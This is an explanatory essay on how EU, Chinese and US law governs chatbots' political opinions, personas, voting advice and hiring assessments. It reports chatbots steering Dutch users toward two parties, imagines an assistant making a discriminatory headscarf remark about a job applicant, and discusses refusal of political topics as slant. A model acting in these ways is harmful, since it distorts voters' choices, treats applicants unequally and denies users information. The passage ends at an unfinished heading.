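# How AI regulation treats contested values, political speech and personas in model behaviour

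## How model outputs come to carry values, and which kinds of law reach them

A large language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to write new text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. People ask them for recipes and computer code, and also whether euthanasia should be legal or which country is to blame for a border clash. A value-laden output is an answer that expresses or presupposes a moral, political, religious or cultural judgement. Many chatbots also have a persona, which is the name, character, tone and claimed identity a company gives them. Governments now regulate both value-laden outputs and personas. The European Union does so mainly through its AI Act, China through content rules for generative AI services, and the United States through purchasing terms, consumer law and civil-rights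 law, within constitutional limits on government control of speech.

The example assistant is an invented general chatbot with a named persona, offered in the EU, the US and China. When a user asks it "Is abortion wrong?", the reply depends on decisions that several groups of people made at different times, and some of those people were not thinking about abortion.

### Facts, contested judgements and mixtures

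A contested judgement is one on which informed people disagree because their values differ, even when they agree on the facts. "Is abortion wrong?" asks for such a judgement, whereas "Up to which week does French law allow abortion?" has a right answer. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) draws the same distinction with immigration, where asking for the current rate is a factual query and asking whether to stop immigration calls for a normative judgement.

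Many questions involve both facts and values. Answering "Do abortion bans work?" requires evidence on how many abortions take place under a ban and what happens to women's health, and a view of what the ban is for. A careful answer separates the two. Even a true statement can carry a judgement, depending on the question it answers. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) imagine a user who asks what share of a budget should go to schools. If the model replies that the current share is 30%, the user may well take this as an endorsement of 30%.

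Deciding which judgements count as contested is also a value judgement, even where most readers will agree with the decision. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, lists "Should euthanasia be legal?" as a moral question on which the model should give context and generally take no stance. It also says the model should state clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong.

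### One question on its way through the stages

In pre-training, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word across a huge collection of web pages and other documents. The result, called a base model, does not reliably answer questions. Given "Is abortion wrong?" it may continue with another question, an essay, or one side of a forum argument, and the mix of text it was trained on affects which. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training data of three openly documented model families and used language models to sort the documents by political leaning. Only about 5% of the pre-training documents leaned either way. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.7 and 2.6 to 1 in pre-training data, and by as much as 6.3 to 1 in the data for later stages. Across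 eight policy issues, the stances in the data correlated strongly with the stances of the models (r = 0.88), and most base models already showed the pattern. Eight issues is a small sample, though, and a correlation does not establish which documents produced which opinion.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It teaches the model how to answer, what to refuse and what character to show, and it usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate sample answers. Bhatia and colleagues tested how this affects opinions by asking Llama and Qwen models 50 questions on each of 11 topics, including abortion, at many points during training. They estimated how likely an answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral, and found that the models' stances shifted quickly. A small Llama model trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an early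 ChatGPT model, became 38 percentage points more likely to stay neutral on immigration, with most of the change in the first tenth of training. The same model trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written exercises, hardly became more neutral and became 15 points more likely to support immigration. The makers of these datasets mainly wanted to teach models to follow instructions, so the way the example assistant answers questions about abortion may come from a dataset that an engineer picked for other reasons.

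Training on human preference ratings usually comes next. Raters compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one, and further training makes answers like the winners more probable. Bhatia and colleagues found that training on UltraFeedback, a widely used set of ratings, changed models' stances rather little, probably because the winning and losing answers differed mostly in style. Under three training methods, no stance on abortion moved by more than 13 points. On climate change, however, one method raised support by 27 points, so their description of the effect as minimal somewhat understates it. When the researchers built pairs of answers that took opposite sides, training on them could shift a model's stance, most strongly where fine-tuning had already inclined it that way.

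Raters' preferences can also differ from what a company's written rules require. OpenAI compared people's rankings of answers with rankings from a model that applied the company's Model Spec. The two agreed about 80% of the time, and political content was one of the areas where disagreements were concentrated.

There is some disagreement about which training stage most shapes a model's values. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven base models with their finished chat versions on invented disputes between two countries. Six of the base models were close to neutral. After post-training, three of the four Chinese-made models had moved towards China and all three Western ones had moved away from it. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from roughly even odds to about 18 to 1 in China's favour. The Qwen result is solid, but the general pattern is less so, because the other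 Chinese models ended close to neutral or somewhat against China, and seven models are too few to rule out chance.

This seems to conflict with Ceron and colleagues' finding that base models already have stances. But Bladon and Bent asked about disputes between states, while Ceron and colleagues asked about policies such as welfare and migration. Bladon and Bent also acknowledge that their base models may have leanings that a forced choice does not reveal. For now, a company that finds slant in its model (a systematic difference in how the model treats opposing political or cultural positions) should not assume it knows where the slant came from. The language of the question may also affect the answer. The French-made Mistral favoured France only when the researchers wrote to it in French, but it avoided the forced choice so often in English that the comparison is unreliable.

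After training, a company can still change a model's answers with a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user writes anything. OpenAI's Model Spec gives the example of a business customer who tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. If a user then asks whether it believes in affirmative action, the model should reply "No" and argue for that position. Without the instruction, it would offer several perspectives. OpenAI concedes that the user may not know about the override. For ChatGPT itself, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) repeats the company's commitment never to use system messages to compromise objectivity on purpose.

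Filters work outside the model, using a list of terms or a second model to check the question on its way in or the answer on its way out. They may return a stock refusal in place of the model's answer. Fisher and colleagues found no filter designed specifically to detect political bias; the common ones screen for unsafe content. If the example assistant's filter is strict about sexual or medical topics, it could block the abortion question even if nobody meant to take a political position.

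A developer can shape the persona at all these stages by writing a character into the sample answers, the ratings and the system prompt. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's account of the character it wants its Claude models to have, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues warn that narrow training can have broad effects. A model that learns always to recommend professional help, even when this does the person no good, might learn more generally to put protecting itself ahead of helping the user. A company that gives the example assistant the voice of a blunt old friend should therefore test whether this also makes the assistant more likely to take sides on abortion.

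### A refusal, a survey or a position

Depending on all this, the example assistant might decline to discuss abortion. It might set out the main views, with the arguments about the moral status of the fetus and a woman's authority over her own body, without taking a side. Or it might say that abortion is wrong, or that it is not, and give reasons.

Refusal is easy to understand and keeps the company out of the argument. But as Fisher and colleagues point out, it leaves people without information they may need, including information about their own rights. A model that refuses only one side's questions is also slanted, even if each refusal is polite. Declining to give an opinion is milder than declining to discuss the subject. *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes a 2023 test in which GPT-4 would not give its opinion on 52 of 62 political statements.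 The 2025 Model Spec still lets a model say it has no opinion, but treats refusal to discuss a polarising topic as a form of agenda.

A survey of views gives the user more information, but someone must still choose which views are reasonable enough to include, and equal space can make a weak claim look as good as a strong one. OpenAI's rule is to give each view attention according to how widely people accept it and how well evidence supports it. Evidence cannot settle whether abortion is wrong, so only the first test remains, and its result would differ between Warsaw and Stockholm.

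A stated position is the most direct of the three and does the most to sway the user toward one side. Fisher and colleagues suggest labelling such answers as partial, but note that a label does not remove the influence. Anthropic's default is that Claude should generally not volunteer political opinions, though businesses that build on Claude may change this within limits.

### The argument that no model is value-free

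Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Comments* (2026) explains that no stage of development produces a purely factual model that a regulator could compare with the finished product. A base model reproduces patterns in text, which records only some of the ways people use language, and on its own it is unfit for most tasks. To make it useful, a developer has to choose sample answers, raters and goals, and those choices encode preferences. The three advocacy groups were objecting to a policy statement that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, had proposed in July 2026. The statement treats accuracy as something developers can suppress by steering, which means deliberately changing a model's training, instructions or filters to serve a chosen objective.

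The law firm ZwillGen makes a similar case in *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), for which it asked three chatbots to name the three most influential Americans of the twentieth century. All three listed Franklin Roosevelt first and included Martin Luther King, but ChatGPT's remaining choice was Einstein, while Claude and Gemini both named Henry Ford. Nobody can say which list is correct. Fisher and colleagues add an older point from philosophy, that a centrist position is also political and that silence tends to favour whichever side is already stronger.

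More capable models will not solve this problem. OpenAI argues that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where success can be tested objectively, but that it does not determine how to weigh one value against another. Askell and colleagues admit that their approach to ethics is "not fully neutral", and aim instead for judgements that a wide range of people could accept.

All this seems right, but it proves less than it may appear to. If the example assistant gives the wrong legal time limit for an abortion, the answer is wrong regardless of who trained the model or why. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation accept that individual facts in an output can be accurate or inaccurate, but they object to describing a model's behaviour as a whole in those terms. ZwillGen stresses that factual reliability is a product of engineering,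 which is a reason to expect more of it from developers. Models can also be compared without a neutral starting point. We can see that Alibaba's post-training moved Qwen a long way towards China even if the base model already carried values. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) recommends factual accuracy together with neutrality on most lawful normative issues. That is workable for the legal time limit and, with some care, for "Is abortion wrong?", but it is harder to apply to mixed questions, where a dispute over values can be mistaken for a dispute over accuracy.

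### The kinds of law

Risk regulation attaches duties to an AI system according to the harm it could do. The main example is the EU AI Act of 2024, which places its fullest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk because of how people use them. The Act does not prescribe answers on abortion or any other subject.

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require those services to uphold the officially listed core socialist values. Compliance therefore depends on the content of an answer as well as on how the company produced it.

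Government purchasing terms bind only companies that want to sell to the government. A US executive order of July 2025 set two standards, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, for the language models that federal agencies buy, and called them the Unbiased AI Principles.

Consumer-deception law concerns differences between what a company tells its customers and what it sells them. In the US the main provision is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which the FTC has used against firms that overstated the accuracy of an AI-text detector or claimed that a chatbot could replace a lawyer. If a company advertises the example assistant as "unbiased", Section 5 could also apply to the assistant's political answers.

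Anti-discrimination law protects people from being treated worse because of traits such as sex, race or religion, in areas such as employment and education. It would be relevant to a grading tool that gave the same proof a lower mark under the name Maria than under the name Mike, an example OpenAI uses in the Model Spec. It would not usually apply to an opinion about abortion that a model gives to everyone alike.

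Free speech guarantees restrain the state, so they limit how far the other kinds of law can go. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a social media platform's choices about which posts to display as protected expression, and the three advocacy groups argue that a developer's choices in training deserve the same protection. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects free expression alongside non-discrimination, dignity and freedom of thought.

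### Provider and deployer

The AI Act places most of its duties on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority in a professional activity. These definitions exclude someone who chats with the example assistant at home.

Suppose a chain of clinics puts the example assistant on its website and adds a system prompt telling it to give patients the law and the medical facts on abortion, but no opinions. Under EU law, the company that built the assistant is the provider and the chain is a deployer. The chain controls the system prompt and perhaps the tone, but it had no say in the training data or the ratings. If the chain instead commissions its own chatbot built on another company's model and markets it under the chain's name, the chain becomes the provider of that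 chatbot, while the other company remains the provider of the model. OpenAI calls its business customers "developers" and Anthropic calls them "operators", but neither term determines which of these roles a customer has.

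## Deciding which duties apply

The company behind the example assistant has to know which laws it must follow before it can decide what the assistant may say about abortion. To find out, it should ask where people will use the assistant, who is responsible for it, what it is for and which model it runs on. It makes sense to ask in that order, since the assistant's European risk class, for instance, does not matter if nobody offers it in the EU.

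### From market to model

According to the European Commission, the AI Act covers anyone, inside or outside the EU, who puts an AI system or a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, or who uses an AI system in the EU. A general-purpose model is one that can perform many different tasks and be built into many products. The Act exempts research before release and systems made only for military, defence or national security purposes.

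An organisation's duties depend on whether it is a provider or a deployer, but a deployer can become a provider. Under Article 25, this may happen if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies such a system, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. Changing the purpose is easy to do by accident. If the clinic chain starts using its website assistant to rank applicants for nursing jobs, it may take on a provider's duties even if it writes no code.

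Which duties apply depends mostly on the system's intended purpose. The Act defines this as the use the provider intends, judged by its instructions, advertising, statements and technical documents. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider cannot rule out high-risk uses in its terms of service while its advertising promotes them. If a provider presents a general-purpose system as suitable for everything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the draft treats the system as intended for those uses too, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable.

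The Commission published the draft for consultation on 19 May 2026. It will not be binding even when final, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The Act gives separate duties to whoever supplies the model. A company that trains its own model and sells a chatbot built on it has both sets of duties.

### The EU's tiers and their dates

The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk and covers general-purpose models in a separate chapter. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and changed several of the Act's dates. It postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late.

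The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine practices that the Act bans, including harmful manipulation, social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The ban on harmful manipulation is the most relevant to a chatbot that expresses opinions. Eight of the bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The ninth, which the Omnibus added, covers systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material and has applied since 2 December 2026.

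High-risk systems, by contrast, are legal. A system can be high-risk because it falls under product safety law, as the software in a medical device does, or because its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas including education, employment, law enforcement and democratic processes. The rules for Annex III systems start on 2 December 2027 and those for products on 2 August 2028. A system already on the market when its rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

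Chatbots normally belong to the transparency tier, where the European Commission also puts "AI social companions". Their providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, and this duty has applied since 2 August 2026. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, points out that the Omnibus did not defer it. The Omnibus only extended the deadline, to 2 December 2026, for providers of generative systems already on the market to make their output detectable as AI-generated. The tiers can overlap, so a high-risk chatbot has transparency duties as well. Systems outside all these tiers, which the Commission once estimated at 85% of the total, have no risk-tier duties under the Act.

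The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and providers of models released before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, a large-scale risk arising from the most capable models, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, or accept a provider's argument that a model above it is not among the most advanced. Its examples of systemic risk include the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". A model's power to persuade can therefore count towards systemic risk even if no product built on the model is high-risk.

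### Why opinions alone do not make a chatbot high-risk

Annex III is an exhaustive list, and it does not include giving opinions. If the example assistant tells a user that abortion is wrong, it is in the same tier as a chatbot that sets out both sides. Even a severe slant does not change a general chatbot's tier, because classification depends on the use its provider intends.

The same model can move into the high-risk class when its purpose changes. Helping a student write an essay on abortion is ordinary chat, but a version made to mark such essays for a school is a high-risk system for evaluating learning outcomes. A tendency to mark down one side of the argument then becomes a compliance problem. The system would still be high-risk if a teacher confirmed each mark because, according to the draft guidelines, human involvement cannot change a system's purpose.

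An exemption covers Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task or improve work a person has already finished. The draft's example is a tool that checks the tone of campaign texts written by people. Systems that profile individuals never qualify. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission wanted to stop requiring providers to register systems they had judged not to be high-risk, but the Omnibus kept a lighter version of the requirement.

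### Point 8(b): elections and referendums

Point 8(b) of Annex III covers AI systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or the way people vote in one. It excludes tools whose output voters do not see directly, such as software for scheduling rallies. The European Commission concludes from this that point 8(b) applies only if the provider intends the system to influence a vote and people are directly exposed to its output.

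The draft interprets the point broadly in most other respects. Voting behaviour includes whether someone votes at all, so a chatbot built to discourage turnout would qualify. The point covers local as well as European elections, and applies whether the deployer is a party, an advocacy group or someone else. A system intended to sway votes is high-risk whether or not it succeeds.

The draft gives three examples of systems covered by the point: a system that targets political advertising, a chatbot that a party uses to win over voters, and an application that asks users about their views and names the closest party. It excludes an election authority's neutral chatbot about polling times, software that drafts slogans for a party to review, and recommender systems that happen to show political content among other things. The point adds safeguards to systems used for political persuasion but does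 not make such persuasion illegal.

The voting-advice example is the least obvious, because the maker of such an application would probably say it intends to inform people, not influence them. The Commission argues that a personalised recommendation can steer people towards particular parties. A questionnaire with fixed scoring is not covered, because the draft does not consider it an AI system.

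### The Dutch test of chatbots as voting aids

There is some evidence of this kind of steering. In October 2025, about a week before a general election, the Dutch data protection authority compared four chatbots with two established online voting aids, Kieskompas and StemWijzer. According to Particle News, the chatbots were ChatGPT, Gemini, Mistral and Grok, and the inputs were simulated voter profiles aligned with the positions of Dutch parties.

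The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, in *AP warns* (2025), reported that chatbots ranked either the far-right PVV or the green-left alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56% of cases, and that one chatbot did so in more than 80%. Dutch News, in *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025), reports shares of 30% for the PVV and 25% for GroenLinks-PvdA. According to the Dutch text in Security Management, D66, SP, VVD and PvdD came first much less often, and BBB, CDA, SGP and DENK almost never did.

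The 56% is hard to interpret without knowing the mix of profiles, since a test with many PVV-leaning profiles should produce many PVV recommendations. The results for the CDA, a centre-right party, are more informative, because Particle News reports that the chatbots almost never suggested it even when a profile matched its platform. The chatbots seem to have pulled right-leaning users towards one party and left-leaning users towards another, so a test that averaged the two might have found little slant. The numbers describe the chatbots as they were in autumn 2025, and the companies have released newer models since.

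A University of Amsterdam (2025) survey indicates how many voters this could affect. Among respondents aged 18 to 34, 17.2% said they were likely to ask AI for voting advice and another 18.6% said they might. Among those aged 55 and over, 5.9% said they were likely to.

The Dutch authority advised voters not to ask chatbots how to vote and called on providers to prevent such use, as Al Jazeera reported in *Don't ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025). It could not use the high-risk rules to enforce that request because they did not yet apply. They will still not apply when France elects a president in April 2027.

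### When a general chatbot recommends a party

Suppose the example assistant, which its maker advertises as a helper for everyday questions, tells a Dutch user to vote for the CDA, although nobody built it to win votes for the party. There is a strong case, based on the Act's wording, that point 8(b) does not apply. The draft supports this reading because it requires electoral influence to be the system's aim, not just a possible side effect.

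The same paragraph of the draft, however, excludes general-purpose systems that have *sufficient safeguards*. Its examples are a chatbot that clearly says it cannot give voting advice, and one that provides only neutral facts about procedures, parties and candidates. This implies that a chatbot without such safeguards may fall within the point. The draft's approach to intended purpose supports the same conclusion, because if a provider presents a chatbot as suitable for any purpose, it is foreseeable that people will ask it for voting advice.

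In *Intentionality Unlocked*, the European Partnership for Democracy reads the draft this way and welcomes the result. But it complains that the rule is "somewhat buried in the drafting" and wants the Commission to specify which safeguards are enough. It expects the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

The draft stretches the meaning of "intention" by inferring it from missing safeguards. The Act separates intended purpose from reasonably foreseeable misuse, and this inference comes close to merging the two. A court might refuse to go that far, but a provider would be unwise to count on it. If an assistant readily names a party whenever a user asks, and nothing in its documentation excludes this, its provider should plan for the high-risk class. The case for high-risk classification is much weaker if a chatbot normally declines and only occasionally names a party.

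Referendums are harder, because an opinion on the issue can amount to advice on the vote. For example, a user might ask the assistant whether abortion is wrong shortly before a national vote on legalising it. If the assistant says no, the user can infer a recommendation to vote for legalisation, even though the assistant has not stated one. The answer is neither a refusal nor neutral information, so the draft's safe examples do not cover it. The provider could reasonably reply that the assistant gives the same answer all year round and has no electoral aim. A cautious provider would have the assistant survey the main views until the vote is over.

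### When the Digital Services Act applies

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and other intermediaries, imposes its strictest duties on services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated as very large. If a designated platform builds the example assistant into its service, the platform's duties to assess and reduce risks extend to the assistant. The AI Act also applies.

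The Commission can also designate a chatbot in its own right if the chatbot fits one of the DSA's categories. On 31 August 2026, it announced that it had designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* that no AI chatbot had been designated before and that OpenAI had until the end of November to comply.

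Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, put the number of ChatGPT search users at 159.1 million. They explain that the duties apply to ChatGPT's search function because that function makes ChatGPT a search engine under the DSA. The DSA's definition requires that users can in principle search the whole web. The duties therefore cover political answers based on a web search. It is less clear how far the Commission will scrutinise answers that the model gives without searching.

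### Scope in China and the United States

China's Interim Measures apply to generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China, including services from abroad. They cover ordinary chat as well as voting advice. They do not cover systems that a company or research institute develops or uses without offering them to the public there.

The US has no general federal law that classifies AI systems by risk. The Unbiased AI Principles apply only to sales to federal agencies, while Section 5 of the FTC Act covers most businesses. Whether civil-rights law applies depends on the activity, so an employer can be liable for discriminatory hiring whether a person or a program did the screening.

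### Four uses of the example assistant

The table assumes that the assistant's maker itself offers each use to the public in all three places.

| Use | Class under the EU AI Act | Main EU date | What could change the class | China and the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Transparency tier | 2 August 2026 | Marketing that promotes a high-risk use or fails to exclude it | Chinese content rules; Section 5 for advertising claims |
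| Voting advice | High-risk under point 8(b) if the assistant matches users with parties | 2 December 2027 | Limiting it to neutral election information, or having it decline | Chinese content rules; Section 5 for claims of neutrality |
| Screening job applicants | High-risk under the employment heading of Annex III | 2 December 2027 | Little, if the assistant evaluates candidates | Chinese content rules; US employment discrimination law |
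| Companionship | Transparency tier | 2 August 2026 | Reading emotions from a user's face or voice | Chinese content rules; Section 5 and some state laws |

Screening is the clearest of the four. Annex III lists the filtering of job applications, and a system that evaluates candidates usually profiles them, which rules out the exemption. This is true even if a recruiter makes the final decision.

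A companion service is a product whose persona is meant to sustain an emotional or social relationship with the user. It falls in the transparency tier because Annex III has no entry for emotional closeness, even though a trusted companion might sway someone's opinions much more than a search box would. Annex III does list emotion recognition, which the Act defines by the use of biometric data. A companion that infers a user's mood from typed words therefore stays in the transparency tier, while one that infers it from the user's voice moves into the high-risk class.

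## Assessing risks to fundamental rights

Screening job applicants brings the heaviest EU duties of the example assistant's four uses. Suppose an employer gives the assistant CVs and recorded video interviews, and the assistant writes a short assessment of each applicant and ranks them. It writes that one woman is a strong candidate but wears a headscarf, "which some clients may not expect". That remark could keep her from getting the job. From 2 December 2027, the AI Act will require the assistant's provider to check for such risks before selling the product, and some employers to check again before using it.

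### The provider's risk-management cycle

Article 9 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage the system's risks throughout its life. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the provider first identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. It then estimates and evaluates the risks from both intended use and foreseeable misuse, such as a recruiter asking which applicants "look like us". Once the system is on the market, the provider adds any risks it finds in the monitoring data. It adopts measures against the risks it has identified and regularly reviews the whole process.

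The provider must first remove or reduce a risk through design, as far as technically feasible. It can then address any remaining risk with controls, and with information and training for deployers. If the assistant could work without the video, a warning about headscarves in the manual would hardly be enough. The provider must also test the system before release, against metrics and thresholds it set in advance.

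Any risk left after all this must be "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and overall. Article 9 does not specify who judges, or by what standard. For hiring systems, the provider judges in practice, because the Act lets it assess its own compliance, although a national authority may later disagree. Suppose tests on pairs of otherwise identical applications show that the assistant ranks the woman in the headscarf lower in 3 pairs out of 100. More training might reduce this to 1 but make other assessments less accurate. Engineers can measure the loss of accuracy, but they cannot determine by measurement whether 1 is low enough. The rate may not matter to a court, since an applicant who loses a job because of her headscarf can have a discrimination claim however rarely this happens.

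*Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, written while the EU was still negotiating the law, called the Commission's approach to acceptable risk unworkable. It recommended weighing reasonableness, costs and benefits when judging risks, with more stakeholder involvement and guidance from regulators. The final Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, but it gives no method for weighing costs against rights. One argument for omitting such a method is that it might allow a provider to trade the equal treatment of a small group for a modest convenience to everyone else. But without one, two honest providers could reach opposite conclusions from the same test results.

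### Examining the data for bias

Article 10 covers the data providers use to train, validate and test high-risk systems. Providers must examine it for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and must take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. It must also suit the place and setting where people will use the system.

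Checking past hiring data for errors is not enough to identify bias. In a field experiment published in 2016, the economist Doris Weichselbaumer sent fictitious applications to German employers. An applicant with a German name received a positive response 18.8% of the time, and one with a Turkish name 13.5%. When the applicant with the Turkish name wore a headscarf in her photograph, the rate fell to 4.2%. A model trained on such decisions could learn to repeat them, even though the records would accurately show what the employers chose. To call the data biased, the provider needs a view of whom the employers should have invited.

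"Representative" is just as open to interpretation. The data could represent past applicants, everyone qualified for the job, or the whole population. If women in headscarves have stopped applying to a firm that never hires them, data representing past applicants would reproduce their exclusion. The provider also has to choose a measure of fairness, such as equal invitation rates across groups or scores that predict job performance equally well in each group. It generally can't satisfy both when the groups' recorded performance differs.

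Checking for religious bias usually requires some data about religion, which EU data protection law treats as sensitive. The AI Act allows providers to use such data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions.

A provider that builds its hiring assistant on another company's model probably can't inspect the pre-training data. For systems developed without training a model, Article 10 applies only to the test data. It is unclear whether this lighter rule covers a provider that only writes a system prompt for somebody else's model. Either way, the provider will have to rely heavily on testing outputs, as in tests of a chatbot for political slant.

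### The deployer's impact assessment

Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The duty falls on public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A clinic chain that provides public healthcare would probably have to assess a tool for ranking nursing applicants. An ordinary law firm could use the same tool on its own applicants without an assessment, even though an applicant who wears a headscarf would face much the same risk of discrimination there.

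The deployer must describe how and for how long it will use the system, which groups of people this is likely to affect, and what harm they might suffer. It must also explain how people will oversee the system and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong, including how those affected can complain. *Article 27* allows it to refer to relevant parts of a data protection impact assessment instead of repeating the work. It then notifies the market surveillance authority of the results, but does not need the authority's approval to go ahead.

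On 16 November 2026 the Commission published a draft questionnaire for these assessments, described in *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, wrote it with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. The Commission is accepting comments until 15 January 2027. Deployers will have to use the final version from 2 December 2027.

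A questionnaire can make a deployer consider religion and dignity, but the deployer still has to judge how serious a harm is. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, by the legal scholar Mantelero (2024), sets out elements for a model template. His *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, prepared in May 2026, advises EU-funded researchers and is not official EU guidance. According to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026), the method rates likelihood and severity on four levels, separately for each right. It uses no numeric scores and does not average across rights, so several mild risks to privacy can't lower the rating of a severe risk to religious equality.

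Who rates the severity also matters, because a Muslim applicant might regard the remark about clients as a serious insult where a manager sees a clumsy sentence. Two human rights organisations, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, published a guide in December 2025 that recommends involving people whom the system may affect, or others who can speak for them. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) summarises the guide in *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The deployer cannot use a severity scale to decide what to do when protecting one right means restricting another.

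### How European law weighs expression against equality

European courts have a settled method for resolving conflicts between fundamental rights. Under Article 52 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, a restriction on a right must have a basis in law, leave the essence of the right intact and serve a legitimate aim, such as protecting the rights of others. It must also be necessary, meaning that no milder measure would work as well. Finally, it must be proportionate, so the loss to one right must not be excessive compared with the gain to the other.

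The EU's Court of Justice applied this method to hiring in *NH v Associazione Avvocatura per i diritti LGBTI* (2020). An Italian lawyer had said on the radio that he would not want to employ homosexual people in his firm, although he was not recruiting at the time. The Court held that EU employment equality law could cover the statement if its connection with the firm's hiring was more than hypothetical. It also found that this restriction on his freedom of expression had a legal basis in the Employment Equality Directive of 2000 and served equal treatment at work. The restriction went no further than necessary, because the directive prohibits only statements that amount to discrimination in employment. The lawyer remains free under the directive to argue about homosexuality in other settings, though national hate speech laws may apply there.

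Dignity makes the weighing harder, because the Charter calls it inviolable. According to the Charter's official explanations, nobody may use any of its rights to harm another person's dignity. Some insults are still legal. The European Court of Human Rights has held since *Handyside v United Kingdom* (1976) that free expression protects ideas that "offend, shock or disturb". Courts look at who is speaking, to whom, on what subject and with what effect.

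These questions were designed for laws and official decisions, and the Charter mainly binds EU institutions and member states. Companies usually encounter it through legislation such as the directive and the AI Act. A provider working through Article 9 has no duty to write a judgment as a court would, but the same questions are a sensible way to test a content rule before adopting it.

### The remark about the headscarf

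Suppose the provider considers a rule that the assistant must never comment on applicants' religious dress. The assistant has no freedom of expression, but its provider does, and the Charter also protects the recruiter's freedom to receive information. The rule has a legal basis in the directive, which prohibits religious discrimination in recruitment, and its aim is equal access to work.

To assess necessity, the provider should consider both milder and stricter alternatives. Telling recruiters to ignore the remark would be milder, but they would already have read it. A filter that blocked every mention of religion would go too far, since it could delete a hospital chaplain's experience from her application. A rule limited to dress restricts recruiters very little, because they remain free to discuss religion and have no evident need for the remark to judge whether an applicant can do the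 job.

The assistant's reason, that "some clients may not expect" it, makes the problem worse because it is close to an argument the Court of Justice rejected in *Bougnaoui* (2017). In that case, a software engineer lost her job after a customer objected to her headscarf, and the Court held that a customer's wishes could not be a genuine occupational requirement.

A harder case is an employer that bans all visible political, philosophical and religious symbols. The Court allowed such rules in principle in *Achbita* (2017). In *WABE* (2021) it required the employer to show a genuine need and apply the rule consistently, and it warned that a ban on only large or conspicuous symbols may be direct discrimination. National law may protect religious freedom more strongly. "Her headscarf conflicts with the dress code" could therefore be an accurate report of a lawful policy or evidence of discrimination,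 depending on the firm, and the assistant cannot tell which. The cautious design keeps dress out of the assessments and has the employer send any dress policy to every applicant in the same words.

A model trained not to mention the headscarf may still rank the applicant lower because of it, and the recruiter will then have lost the only visible sign that it affected the ranking. The provider should therefore control what the model writes and also either withhold the video from it or test it on paired applications that differ only in the headscarf. If the system analyses faces, the provider must also check the Act's ban on using biometric data to deduce a person's religion, although a headscarf is clothing and probably does not count as biometric data on its own.

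A user might instead ask the general chatbot whether employers should be allowed to ban headscarves. The question calls for a contested judgement in a public debate, and no applicant's job depends on the answer. A law against answering would therefore be very hard to justify, even if some readers found the answer offensive.

### The Code of Practice for the most capable models

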